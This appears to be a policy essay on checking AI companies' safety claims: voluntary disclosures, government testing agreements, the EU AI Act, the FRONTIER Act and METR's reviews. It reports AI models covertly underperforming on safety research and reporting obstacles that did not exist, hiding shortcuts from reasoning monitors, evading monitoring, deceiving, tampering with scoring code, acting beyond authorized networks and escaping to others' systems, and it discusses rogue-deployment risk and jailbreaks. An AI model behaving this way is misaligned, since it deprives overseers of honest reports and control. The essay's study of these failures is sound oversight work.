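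Anthropic defends the change by arguing that if a careful developer pauses alone, less careful ones will set the pace, and the world could end up less safe. This may be true, but it was just as true in 2023, when Anthropic made the pledge, and governments and customers may have relied on the pledge since. If a company keeps a promise only until a competitor makes it hard to keep, outsiders learn little from the promise about what the company will do under pressure. Because the policy was public, though, anyone could compare the old and new versions and see the change, which nobody outside would have noticed in an internal policy.

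### Who may test without permission

Companies also decide who may check their claims. Their terms of service usually forbid users to bypass safeguards, reverse-engineer the system or generate prohibited content. Safety researchers often have to do these things. Around the start of 2024, the film artist Reid Southen reported that Midjourney had banned him while he was testing whether its image generator would reproduce scenes from copyrighted films.

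In March 2024, Shayne Longpre of MIT and colleagues asked AI companies for two kinds of "safe harbor" in an open letter that hundreds of people signed. A legal safe harbor is a promise not to sue researchers who test a model in good faith and responsibly report what they find, and a technical one protects their accounts from suspension. Longpre and colleagues argued that some companies' access programs for researchers weren't an adequate substitute, because a company could favor the researchers it liked.

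A company has some reason to hesitate, because it can't easily tell whether a person asking for bomb-making instructions is a researcher or a criminal. The proposal tried to deal with this by having universities or other trusted bodies vet researchers in advance, or by letting suspended researchers appeal to an independent reviewer. Neither option would protect someone who harmed people or broke the law.

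In March 2025, Longpre and a larger group extended the idea from protecting researchers to handling the flaws they find. They proposed a standard form for reporting flaws and a central body to pass reports on to every company affected, and they asked companies to run disclosure programs that cover more than conventional security bugs. A central body would help because the same trick often works on several companies' models, so a researcher who reports it only to OpenAI may leave Google's users exposed.

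Few companies have clearly changed their terms. Longpre and colleagues reported in 2024 that OpenAI had extended its existing protection for security researchers to some model safety research in response to an early draft of their proposal, though the exact scope remained unclear. Cohere's terms also allowed adversarial testing under certain conditions. More recently, the Future of Life Institute credited Meta with paying for reports of flaws related to catastrophic risk. Such payments give researchers a reason to report problems, but the company still decides which flaws qualify.

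The 2025 transparency index provides a partial check, because one of its indicators covers whether a company discloses its policy on legal action against good-faith evaluators. It is one of seven indicators on monitoring after release. IBM earned all seven points, so it must have disclosed such a policy. Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI earned none, so they had not disclosed one. A company earns the point for disclosing its policy, even if the policy offers researchers no protection.

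### Bad news that companies volunteered

Several disclosures that AI companies made in the second half of 2026 were unflattering to them. On November 4, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra did worse work on some safety research without telling the people who had asked for it. Staff had noticed the model abandoning working solutions and reporting obstacles that either didn't exist or that it had caused itself. According to thezvi, in *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, one project to evaluate sabotage by AI models was stuck for days with Astra and moved quickly once the researchers switched to another model.

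OpenAI then ran an experiment to measure the effect. According to *OpenAI 自曝 GPT-6 Astra 异常行为*, from the Chinese technology site IT之家, the researchers gave Astra pairs of coding tasks with the same technical content. They changed only the names, comments and documentation, so that one version looked like safety research and the other like work on making AI more capable. Astra completed about 10% of the hidden grading items in the safety version and 16% in the capability version. The older GPT-5.6 Sol showed almost no gap.

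| Attempts that OpenAI included | Gap between the two versions |
| --- | --- |
| All | 6 percentage points |
| Without explicit refusals | 5 |
| Also without attempts where the reasoning showed a decision to withhold help | 4.7 |
| Also without attempts where the reasoning showed any ethical doubt | 0.75 |

Most of the gap therefore came from attempts in which Astra briefly expressed an ethical doubt, then carried on without refusing or openly deciding to do less. OpenAI's simplest explanation is that Astra was too cautious. It found no evidence that Astra was trying to obstruct safety research, though it couldn't rule out motives that didn't appear in Astra's written reasoning.

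This damaged OpenAI, which had just advertised the model as the world's most aligned. It also weakened the case for letting AI systems do safety research, and the company's critics immediately cited it. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the dangers of advanced AI, called it a signal that the company should back off from using AI to build better AI.

Google disclosed a training error in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026). During one run, it had accidentally let a penalty for taking shortcuts apply to the model's written reasoning. The model then discussed shortcuts openly 61% less often, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. The penalty had taught the model to conceal its shortcuts. Any company that trains a model's reasoning could make the same mistake, so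 other developers can learn from it.

OpenAI volunteered other bad news. At Astra's launch, its *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* disclosed that models of that class could evade the company's monitoring of their reasoning when testers told them to try. In September, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra and publicly explained why. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* lists the reasons as deception and a failure to stay within users' limits. The system card for its successor reported that the new models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when describing their work. It also reported worse resistance to jailbreaks, and thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* commended OpenAI for stating this plainly.

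Some of these disclosures may have been self-interested. OpenAI's staff first noticed Astra's underperformance on August 20, 11 weeks before the company published its report, and a MIRI employee had publicly complained of similar behavior in September. The problem might have become public anyway, and in Dye's model a company has less to gain from silence when outsiders suspect it has bad news. Announcing a cancelled release also makes a company look careful. But outsiders would have struggled to measure the gap between the two versions of the coding tasks with any confidence, and Google was not required to describe its training error.

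Both disclosures concerned odd behavior that researchers found inside the company and that harmed nobody outside it. OpenAI and other developers were often much slower to disclose that their agents had escaped and reached other people's systems. These cases fit Wan and colleagues' suggestion that companies withhold information because they fear lawsuits, but there are too few to establish a rule. Outsiders don't know how many similar findings the companies left unpublished.

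### What a mandate might do to this candor

A law could require more detail about routine tests without much risk of discouraging this kind of disclosure. METR's *November 2025 Progress Report* (2025) mentions STREAM, a standard for the information companies should share to show that their evaluations are rigorous. STREAM so far covers chemical and biological weapons. If a company had to meet such a standard whenever it cited a test as evidence of safety, readers could better judge whether the result supported the company's conclusion.

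No such list would have led to OpenAI's report, because nobody drafting a law would have thought to ask whether a model works less hard when its task mentions safety. A broader duty to publish every unfavorable finding would cover the report, but if Matthews and Postlewaite are right, that duty could also discourage companies from looking for such findings. When OpenAI's researchers complained about Astra, the company could have just told them to use a different model, but it ran an experiment that it had no obligation to run.

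Lawsuits could also discourage voluntary disclosure. California's complaint uses OpenAI's admissions against it, and other companies' lawyers will have noticed. A court or regulator could reduce this problem by treating a prompt and complete voluntary report as a reason for a lower penalty, without excusing the harm.

A mandate could, however, make it easier for companies to be honest. At present, a competitor whose model has the same fault as Astra can look better than OpenAI by staying silent. If every large developer had to run the same comparison and publish the result, OpenAI would no longer be at a disadvantage for having gone first. Companies could still avoid looking for new problems, but they couldn't ignore one that a competitor had already found.

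OpenAI and Google published these findings in 2026, when SB 53 had been in force for most of the year, which gives some reason to think that companies can be candid even when the law mandates disclosure. SB 53 is a light disclosure law, and it evidently didn't stop them. A stricter one might, particularly if it punished companies more reliably for what they reported than for what they concealed.

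## Government access: testing agreements and legal powers

A government that doubts a company's account of its model can ask to test the model. The British and American governments have tested models almost entirely by agreement with the companies. Neither had a law entitling it to examine a frontier model, so their testers worked with the access the companies provided, for as long as the companies allowed.

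### From Bletchley to the first joint tests

In November 2023, Britain hosted the first international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. There, a group of governments and leading developers, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, backed a plan for governments to test new models before release. The plan wasn't legally binding, and it didn't settle which version of a model a company would hand over, how long testers would have, or what would happen if a test went badly.

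Politico reported in April 2024 that most of the leading companies still weren't giving the British institute access to their models before release, with Google DeepMind the main exception. Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark said testing models before release was a nice idea but very difficult to implement. Companies also didn't want separate tests in every country. The US and UK agreed that month to coordinate their testing, which partly addressed this objection.

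In August 2024, the US AI Safety Institute, as CAISI was then called, signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. Each company agreed to provide major new models before and after release. The American and British institutes jointly tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet in October and OpenAI's o1 in December, both before launch.

Both tests covered hacking, biology and software development. The American testers found that Claude solved 32.5% of a set of 40 hacking challenges, slightly fewer than the 35% solved by the best comparison model. o1 solved 45%, only four challenges more than that comparison model, and the difference could partly be luck. The testers also tried known jailbreaks on Claude, and most worked.

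Both institutes said they had limited time for testing. They also warned that o1 had trouble using the test software's tools, so its score may have understated its ability. They published the Claude results four weeks after the model's release and the o1 results about two weeks after. Neither report described any changes a company had made because of the tests.

### Tests that led to repairs

OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes one project with each institute. CAISI examined ChatGPT Agent, a product that can operate a computer and use websites for its user. CAISI got early access to learn how the system worked, but did its security testing on the released product.

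CAISI found two new flaws that could, in some circumstances, have let a skilled attacker control the computer the agent was using and impersonate the user on other websites. CAISI's demonstration attack worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day of hearing about them, but they had already reached customers despite the early access.

The British project started earlier in the development process and lasted longer. UK AISI began testing OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse in May 2025 and continued through the releases of ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August. OpenAI supplied helpful-only models, unreleased versions of its safeguards and the chain of thought of the models that monitor users. It also switched off some protections so the testers could examine others separately.

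The two teams met about once a week. UK AISI would find a weakness, OpenAI would strengthen the safeguards, and UK AISI would test them again. UK AISI filed more than a dozen detailed reports. OpenAI responded to some by changing the product and to others by retraining its filters or changing how it enforced its rules.

| Model tested | Access | Time | Changes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 2024 | Model before release | Limited, according to the testers | None reported |
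| o1, 2024 | Model before release | Limited, according to the testers | None reported |
| ChatGPT Agent, by CAISI, 2025 | Early access, then the released product | Testing in July | Two flaws fixed after release |
| ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, by UK AISI, 2025 | Helpful-only models, prototype safeguards, monitors' reasoning | May to August | Repeated repairs before and around release |

The results differed partly because the tests had different purposes. The 2024 tests mainly measured what the models could do, and a company can't patch a model's general hacking ability the way it patches a software flaw. The British project also had three months instead of a short period just before launch, which gave OpenAI time to act on what the testers found.

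OpenAI has an interest in showing that the arrangement works, and it could have chosen not to publish an account of a project that went badly. Its account also reports UK AISI's view that the safeguards became substantially stronger. By the end, finding a method that beat the whole system took sophisticated techniques and set off many warnings. OpenAI had turned off account bans for the testers, but a real attacker would probably have been banned before succeeding.

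NIST, the American standards agency that houses CAISI, confirms that Anthropic also made security improvements after working with the two institutes. UK AISI says its purpose is to inform governments about AI's risks and help developers strengthen their systems. The second aim gives companies a reason to cooperate, since they get skilled testing in return for access.

### The agreements in 2026

On May 5, 2026, CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It had also renegotiated its earlier partnerships to fit the Trump administration's priorities. The new agreements allow testing in classified settings and let specialists from across the government take part. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) called this a sharp change for a White House that had put rapid innovation first.

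Britain's arrangements remain voluntary too. The government signed legally non-binding memorandums of understanding with Anthropic in February 2025 and OpenAI in July 2025, and agreed a research partnership between UK AISI and Google DeepMind in December 2025.

The American system became more formal on June 2, when an executive order gave officials 60 days to write a framework for reviewing frontier models. Under the order, companies can give the government access up to 30 days before release. That is about as long as the 20 business days the European Code treats as appropriate for most evaluations, but it is a maximum, so a company could submit a model two days before launch and still take part.

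Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, describes three reviews from that summer, each of which went differently:

- In June, the government put export controls on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which effectively took them off the market. Officials worked with Anthropic to strengthen the models' security before the models became available again.
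- Officials worked closely with OpenAI before it released GPT-5.6 on July 9.
- Google said on July 21 that it had given the government its 3.5 Flash Cyber model before release.

The Anthropic case is the clearest example of a government review changing the terms of customers' access to a frontier model. But the government's leverage came from export law, not from the testing agreement. The June order says the framework is not a licensing requirement, but a company deciding whether to join a voluntary review now knows that the government can stop its sales by other means.

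The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, objects that these reviews are informal and ad hoc, and says companies need a checklist they can complete in advance. This criticism would apply even if every decision so far had been sensible, because a company can't prepare for standards that officials make up during the review.

### An accord without terms

In September 2026, executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed a list of voluntary safety commitments at the White House. According to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, they promised to monitor what their systems can do and whether the systems follow human intentions. They also promised to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" to assess their safety practices.

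The field had no common standards for how evaluators should work with companies or what their reports should include, so a company could keep the promise by choosing a friendly evaluator and giving it only a few days with a finished product. Some evaluators have adopted a voluntary standard called AEF-1, which has them disclose their working conditions and conflicts of interest. NPR reports that OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models' biological capabilities, five business days with Astra before release. SecureBio cut back its plans and ended up with four, although AEF-1 says an independent evaluation often needs at least 20.

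Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies AI capabilities, told NPR that outside evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days' notice to test a model before release. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, blamed the companies' bargaining power and said only a law could change it. A law would have to specify how extensive the evaluations must be, because merely requiring companies to hire an evaluator would leave SecureBio with the same four days.

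### What the European Union can demand

The EU AI Act gives the AI Office a legal right to test a model. The Office normally starts by requesting documents and information. If these are not enough to establish whether the company complies, the Office can evaluate the model itself. It can also evaluate a model to investigate a systemic risk, especially after a warning from the scientific panel that advises it. Before any evaluation, the Office must consult the AI Board, which represents the member states.

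The Office can appoint independent experts to do the testing. It can demand access through an API or other technical means, and the Act specifically includes source code. The Act doesn't list researchers' categories of access, but its wording is broad enough to support a demand to fine-tune a model or see its activations.

A company that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. If the evaluation reveals a serious systemic risk, the Commission can require the company to reduce that risk, and can restrict the model or order it off the European market. These enforcement powers took effect on August 2, 2026.

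The powers have limits. They apply to models on the European market, so they may not cover a company that uses a model only inside its American offices. The Office also has to notice a problem, and its results may stay confidential to protect trade secrets. Each evaluation also needs qualified people, either Office staff or outside experts.

European rules also cover private evaluators. NPR points out that hiring one is recommended in Europe but not legally required. The Act lets a company evaluate its own model, but signatories to the Code of Practice commit to having qualified outsiders evaluate a model for each systemic risk before release.

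The Code lets a company skip the outside evaluation if its model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough, or if it searches for a qualified evaluator and can't find one. The Code's example of a sufficient search is a public call open for 20 business days. The exception for failed searches is reasonable when there are few qualified evaluators, but a company could qualify for it more easily by offering terms that good evaluators won't accept.

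After release, signatories have to give some outside evaluators free access to the model's most capable version, its chain of thought and the version with the fewest safeguards. They also agree not to sue evaluators who test in good faith and follow the Code's conditions. Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed the Code in 2025. xAI signed only the safety chapter, which contains these rules. Meta refused to sign, so it has to show in some other way that it complies with the Act.

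### American powers to compel

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 used the Defense Production Act to require developers of the largest AI models to give the US government their safety test results. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects consumers and competition, can order companies to answer questions for a study even if it doesn't suspect them of breaking the law. In September 2025 it sent such orders to seven companies with chatbots that people use as companions, including Alphabet, Meta, OpenAI and xAI. It asked how they test for and limit harm to children and teenagers.

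This power lets the FTC obtain documents that no company would publish, and lying to a federal agency is a crime. But the FTC receives only the company's description of its tests and can't run its own. The inquiry also covers only one kind of product and one group of users, so officials wouldn't learn from it whether a model could help with a cyberattack.

States have moved toward private audits. An article from an advocacy group, Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, describes the laws that three of them enacted in 2026:

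| State | Law | What it does |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Illinois | SB 315 | Requires frontier developers to have an independent audit every year, with rules on auditors' access and on keeping and publishing the results |
| California | SB 813 | Has a state agency convene working groups to write standards for auditors |
| California | AB 1405 | Creates a register of AI auditors and bans unregistered ones |
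| Virginia | HB 797 | Has a legislative commission study how to license auditors |

Of Illinois, California and Virginia, only Illinois requires frontier developers to be audited. California and Virginia are working on the supply of auditors first, which makes some sense because a mandate achieves little without competent auditors. A New York State Senate bill would combine the two approaches by requiring large developers, from 2029, to use only state-accredited verifiers for a mandatory annual report.

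### The FRONTIER Act

The most detailed federal proposal is the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), H.R. 9925, which Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in July 2026. It has two levels of outside review, which depend on a company's revenue and its spending on AI development over the previous three years.

| | Large developer | Very large developer |
| --- | --- | --- |
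| Revenue over three years | More than $50 million | More than $5 billion |
| AI development spending over three years | At least $1 billion | At least $10 billion |
| Outside review | Annual compliance audit | The annual audit, plus a licensed verifier reporting at least every six months |
| Main issue | Did the company follow its own safety framework? | Is the framework good enough, and does it work? |

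Suppose a company's framework promises to test hacking ability once a year. The company would pass a compliance audit if it ran the test, but a licensed verifier could conclude that yearly testing is too infrequent for a company that releases a model every two months. The compliance audit would be a little stronger than this example suggests, because a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would set minimum requirements for the frameworks.

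The annual auditor would have access to the records, staff and systems reasonably needed for the audit. The company could insist that the auditor work on its premises and take no copies. Neither side could have a financial interest in the other, and the company couldn't make payment depend on the result. The company would have to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it.

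The verifier would also cover models that the company uses only internally, which existing disclosure laws handle poorly. It would judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. This is much harder than judging whether a company followed its rules, and two competent verifiers could easily disagree. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) warns that it is notoriously difficult even to build tests that measure what assessors intend.

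The bill has several protections against softened reports. The verifier would send each report to the government and the company at the same time, so the company couldn't negotiate changes before officials saw it. The verifier would also have to state in the report any important limits on its access. Officials could read the unredacted version and challenge redactions in the public one. They could also order an extra assessment to reproduce an earlier finding, much like the back-checks in Gujarat.

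But the company would still choose and pay its verifier, as plants in Gujarat did before the reform. The verifier would therefore gain from a reputation for leniency, although it would have more to lose if someone exposed its leniency. The government could revoke its license if the models it had approved turned out to be inadequately safe.

A verifier could keep its license in that situation if it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate remedy that the company didn't carry out. This rule rewards thoroughness, but it gives verifiers a reason to recommend a remedy for every conceivable fault. A long list of minor recommendations could obscure the serious ones, as irrelevant detail does in a company's own filings. The bill also makes licensed verifiers largely immune from lawsuits over a catastrophe, except for willful misconduct. That may encourage more organizations to apply,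 but it removes one reason for verifiers to be careful.

A company that broke these rules, for example by resisting a verifier, could face a penalty of up to $1 million for each day the violation lasted. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office, a verifier who found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer it to the Secretary of Commerce. The Secretary could then suspend the model's development, release or internal use. A provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90 unless the Secretary made a new finding. The company could challenge either order in court.

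### An unfinished bill

The FRONTIER Act grew out of a 269-page draft called the Great American AI Act. Obernolte and Trahan split the draft into separate bills because as many as eight House committees would have had to consider it, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). The safety bill went to the Energy and Commerce Committee, where Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists three Republican and three Democratic sponsors.

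OpenAI supports parts of the bill, including the independent audits. This was the first time the company had backed a federal mandate for outside assessment, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. A company that already pays for such reviews loses little from a rule that requires its competitors to do the same.

The bill also appealed to developers because it would stop states from imposing their own duties on the same subjects. As introduced, it targeted the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois, including the Illinois audits. On November 19, Trahan released an outline of a new version that would override only weaker state laws. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reported ten days later that the full text hadn't appeared.

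Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) add in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that the new version would require disclosure and audits when companies use AI to build better AI. Obernolte hadn't agreed to the changes by December 1, and Trahan might go ahead alone. Democrats had just won majorities in both chambers of the next Congress, which begins in January 2027. Bills that haven't passed by then expire, so Trahan will probably have to reintroduce the bill.

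Two bills from Representative Ted Lieu compete with this one. He is drafting one on testing, auditing and disclosure, and has already introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would let the Department of Homeland Security order a system slowed or shut down. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that the act excludes incidents during structured testing and covers only systems offered to others. The Hugging Face attack, which helped prompt the act, began inside a test of an unreleased model, so the act might not cover it.

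### Private verifiers or government reviewers

Representative Josh Gottheimer wants mandatory government review of AI models. In June, he argued that voluntary assessment isn't enough for models that could threaten cybersecurity (Miller, 2026, *Rep. Gottheimer's Call for Mandatory AI Assessment Frameworks*). The Great American AI Act relied instead on private audits after training. IAPP's *A view from DC* notes that the act gave no agency a veto over a release. The FRONTIER Act kept the private audits but added emergency orders.

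Government reviewers wouldn't depend on developers for their next contract, and they can use classified information about attackers that a private firm may never see. Private verifiers can hire faster and pay more. A company that distrusts one private verifier can also switch to another, which helps the company but is the main weakness of private verification for the public.

The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines a proposal for a mandatory CAISI evaluation before every release. CAISI couldn't block a model, and a company could release it if CAISI missed the deadline. The requirement would therefore depend on CAISI having enough staff to finish evaluations on time. The institute also notes that because there are roughly five frontier companies, government assessments could be quicker to set up than a new industry of private assessors.

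The government could probably manage the number of reviews, though perhaps not their difficulty. If five companies each released a major model every two months and each review took a month, two or three reviews would be running at any time. CAISI's 40 evaluations average about two a month over the 20 months after the first agreements. But that count doesn't show how thorough the evaluations were, and a single review of a company's internal use of AI could require more people than several short tests of finished models.

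### The risks of letting governments in

Governments could leak what they learn, as METR nearly did in 2026. A database of results from several companies' unreleased models is a better target than one company's database. Classified settings lower this risk, but they let fewer people check the work.

Testing can do harm. OpenAI reports that during a hacking test run by UK AISI in 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol took two actions outside the simulated network that the testers had authorized it to attack. The testers had given the agents internet access without clearly telling them how they were allowed to use it. A government that removes a model's safeguards to measure its abilities is running a more dangerous system than the one the public gets, so it needs to contain the model at least as well as the developer does.

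Political interference is a more immediate concern in the United States. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* reports that Collin Burns, who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, lost the job of CAISI director after four days. The government can use test results against companies it dislikes or to favor national industry. CAISI is the industry's main contact point in the government and also assesses how American AI compares with foreign AI. In 2025 it published a critical evaluation of DeepSeek's Chinese models, but it keeps most of its findings on unreleased American models private. The difference has an innocent explanation, since anyone can download DeepSeek's models and test them without making promises to the company, but the public still gets a one-sided set of results.

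The White House announced on August 3 that the review framework was complete but wouldn't disclose what was in it, who had seen it or when companies would start using it, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations objected to having "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology. Nolan's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reports that smaller AI labs were unhappy too. They couldn't prepare for criteria they didn't know, while the largest companies met officials to discuss the draft.

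Some secrecy is necessary, but that doesn't justify hiding basic facts. The government could publish a list of the models it has reviewed, with the number of days and the kind of access for each, without revealing any findings. Outsiders would at least know whether officials had seen a new model. Secrecy also means people can mistake a release after a review for official approval when officials had serious doubts but no power to act on them.

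Government testers, like private evaluators, depend on companies' goodwill to be invited to the next test. That dependence affects what they can find and what they feel able to report. The reports from 2024 show the effects of companies losing interest.

Compelling companies by law would solve only part of this. A law can order a company to provide a helpful-only model by a certain date, but it can't easily make the company's engineers build special test versions or meet the testers every week, as OpenAI's did in 2025. A company that resents a review can do only what the request strictly requires and give the testers no further help. Lawmakers could make the most important terms compulsory, such as 20 business days with a helpful-only version, and let testers and companies agree on anything beyond that.

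## Independent reviews and an incident investigation

Nonprofit evaluators depend on companies' goodwill even more than government testers do, because no government backs their requests. METR has one of the longest public records of relying on that goodwill. Over three and a half years, its access grew from early versions of GPT-4 to six days inside OpenAI with more than a thousand transcripts.

### From informal tests to written assurances

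METR began as a team at the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, and became a separate organization in December 2023. Before OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, the team tested whether the model could copy itself to other computers, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. It found the model ineffective at these tasks. But OpenAI hadn't let the team fine-tune the model, and the team never had the version that customers got, which could handle longer inputs and solved some problems better. OpenAI acknowledged in its system card that a reliable judgment would require testing the final version and letting the testers do their own fine-tuning.

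Some people took this work for an audit, so METR published a correction. It said it hadn't audited GPT-4 or Anthropic's Claude, and that both projects were informal pilots or research collaborations. METR had worked under a confidentiality agreement that gave it no right to tell outsiders what it found, and there was no formal expectation that its results would affect a release. If it had found something alarming, it would have had to rely on the company to act.

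By April 2025, when OpenAI released its reasoning model o3, METR was publishing its own reports. METR said it had tested o3 for a relatively short time and with simple agent software, so more effort would probably have brought out more ability. It still caught o3 trying to cheat in 1–2% of task attempts, for example by tampering with the code that measured its performance.

For GPT-5, released that August, METR asked for information as well as access. It gave OpenAI an "assurance checklist" of assumptions that its conclusions relied on but that it couldn't test itself, such as whether training had put pressure on the model to hide its reasoning. OpenAI responded with its own attestations.

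OpenAI reviewed METR's report before publication. METR's Lucas Sato later said the public version left out details and exact wording from the checklist, some longer extracts of the model's reasoning, and some context about an interim report METR had sent OpenAI on August 1. Sato said that the omissions didn't affect METR's conclusions or tone, and that such a review was reasonable for a report that wasn't meant as formal oversight. That's fair, but the exact wording of the checklist would have been especially useful to outside experts, because a small change in wording can turn a firm assurance into a vague one.

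### Reviewing a company's own argument

In October 2025, METR published its first review of an Anthropic risk report, the pilot report on sabotage. METR checked whether Anthropic's evidence supported the report's conclusion, and didn't build its own case about how dangerous the models were. Reviewing a company's argument is much less work than a full assessment, but the company decides which threats and arguments the reviewer sees first.

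METR (2025) received redacted and unredacted drafts of the pilot report and other internal material, then got further evidence from Anthropic in writing and in conversation. Both the report and the review went through several revisions as a result. METR agreed with Anthropic's overall assessment of the risk and found the evidence reasonably complete, but objected to some of the reasoning.

The next review, in March 2026, covered the sabotage report for Claude Opus 4.6. METR (2026) saw five passages that Anthropic had withheld from the public, and Anthropic answered more than two dozen of its questions. Anthropic revised the report during the review, so METR published two reviews, one of the February 11 version and one of the version it received on March 3, with an appendix explaining how they differed. If METR had published only the second, readers wouldn't have known about any weaknesses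 that Anthropic had fixed in between.

METR's third review, *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (May 2026), was the most critical of the three. Anthropic had argued that there was very little catastrophic risk from Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, automating research and development. METR concluded that Anthropic's report didn't adequately support this claim. METR again published an original and an updated review, and expected Anthropic to change its public report.

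This is useful evidence that reviewers invited by a company don't always approve. But a badly supported conclusion can still be true, and the criticism came about three months after customers started using Opus 4.6, too late to influence its release.

### When a redaction matters

METR judges the redactions in a company's report by two criteria. In its review of the pilot report, METR (2025) found that reasons Anthropic had stated publicly justified the redactions on balance, and that the public version accurately showed where they were. Requiring public reasons stops a company from relying on ones that outsiders can't dispute, and showing where the redactions are lets readers see that something is missing. Readers still need a reviewer who has seen both versions to check whether the stated reasons fit the hidden text.

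When one of its own reports contains redactions, METR states briefly at the top whether the missing information was important to its conclusions. By November 2026, METR's terms with Anthropic let it disclose whether the company had redacted anything and whether any findings depended significantly on the redacted material, according to METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report (August 2026)* (2026).

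In the summer of 2026, METR ran a pilot at OpenAI with Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to use AI systems safely when they may be untrustworthy. According to Reuters' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, the two groups couldn't independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted from their public summary.

METR's test for its own reports also depends on what METR set out to learn. Suppose a company removes from a report the number of times its monitoring system failed in a month. The removal might not affect METR's conclusion that the overall risk is low, so METR could truthfully say that nothing important to its conclusions was missing. But an insurer or a large customer comparing two companies might consider that number the most important one in the report.

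### Four companies at once

In May 2026, METR published the Frontier Risk Report, which was its own assessment rather than a review of someone else's. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, along with non-public information about what those models could do, how staff used and monitored them, and how fast the companies were progressing. METR wrote a private report for each company. After each company approved which of its non-public information METR could use, METR wrote the public report.

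In the report, METR examines whether AI agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It organized the evidence into means (what harmful things the agents are capable of), motive (whether they might try) and opportunity (whether the company's safeguards would stop them). METR concluded that between mid-February and mid-March 2026, internal agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small rogue deployment, but lacked the means to make one very hard to shut down. It expected this limit to weaken substantially within months.

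Outsiders could hardly have reached this conclusion from the companies' system cards. In a progress report for its supporters, METR (2026) argues that its deep access let it bound the risk without the caveats that earlier projects needed. METR has an interest in saying so, but the argument is sound, because an evaluator who has tested only public models always has to allow for the possibility of a stronger one inside the company.

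The terms gave METR more independence than before. Some of its earlier agreements had required it to submit reports for a company's approval, but this time no company could approve or block the public report. Each company got a draft a week before publication as a courtesy.

But each company could also leave the project without METR telling anyone, until it approved the use of its non-public information. A fifth company could have joined, disliked its private report and left without readers knowing. The option to leave quietly probably made it easier for the four that stayed to join, because none of them risked a public withdrawal. It also means that the four may look better than a random sample of developers would.

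METR also admits that it designed the process and made some judgment calls with its relationships with the companies in mind. It left out some unflattering claims that it considered neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, let companies remove several details that supported its main findings, and tried not to invite comparisons between companies. Leaving out claims you can't defend is good practice, but avoiding comparisons is harder to justify, because customers and officials need to know which company has the weakest monitoring before they can put pressure on it.

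### What the withheld examples changed

Anthropic published its second regular risk report in August 2026. It covered February to July and ran to 186 pages, according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic had raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low".

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed one section of Anthropic's risk report for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They describe their review as relatively lightweight. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and did not have the employee-like access that Anthropic announced for METR in October. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it, but did neither. METR made only minor changes in response to Anthropic's comments.

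Their best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk was low. But they attributed this mainly to the models not being capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and much less to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". The reason for the low risk matters because a model's lack of ability protects people only until the company builds a more capable one, while a good safeguard might keep working.

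The internal version also included examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public. After reading them, Jurkovic and colleagues thought that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. This is among the clearest evidence of what access adds, because the reviewers and the public read different versions of the same report.

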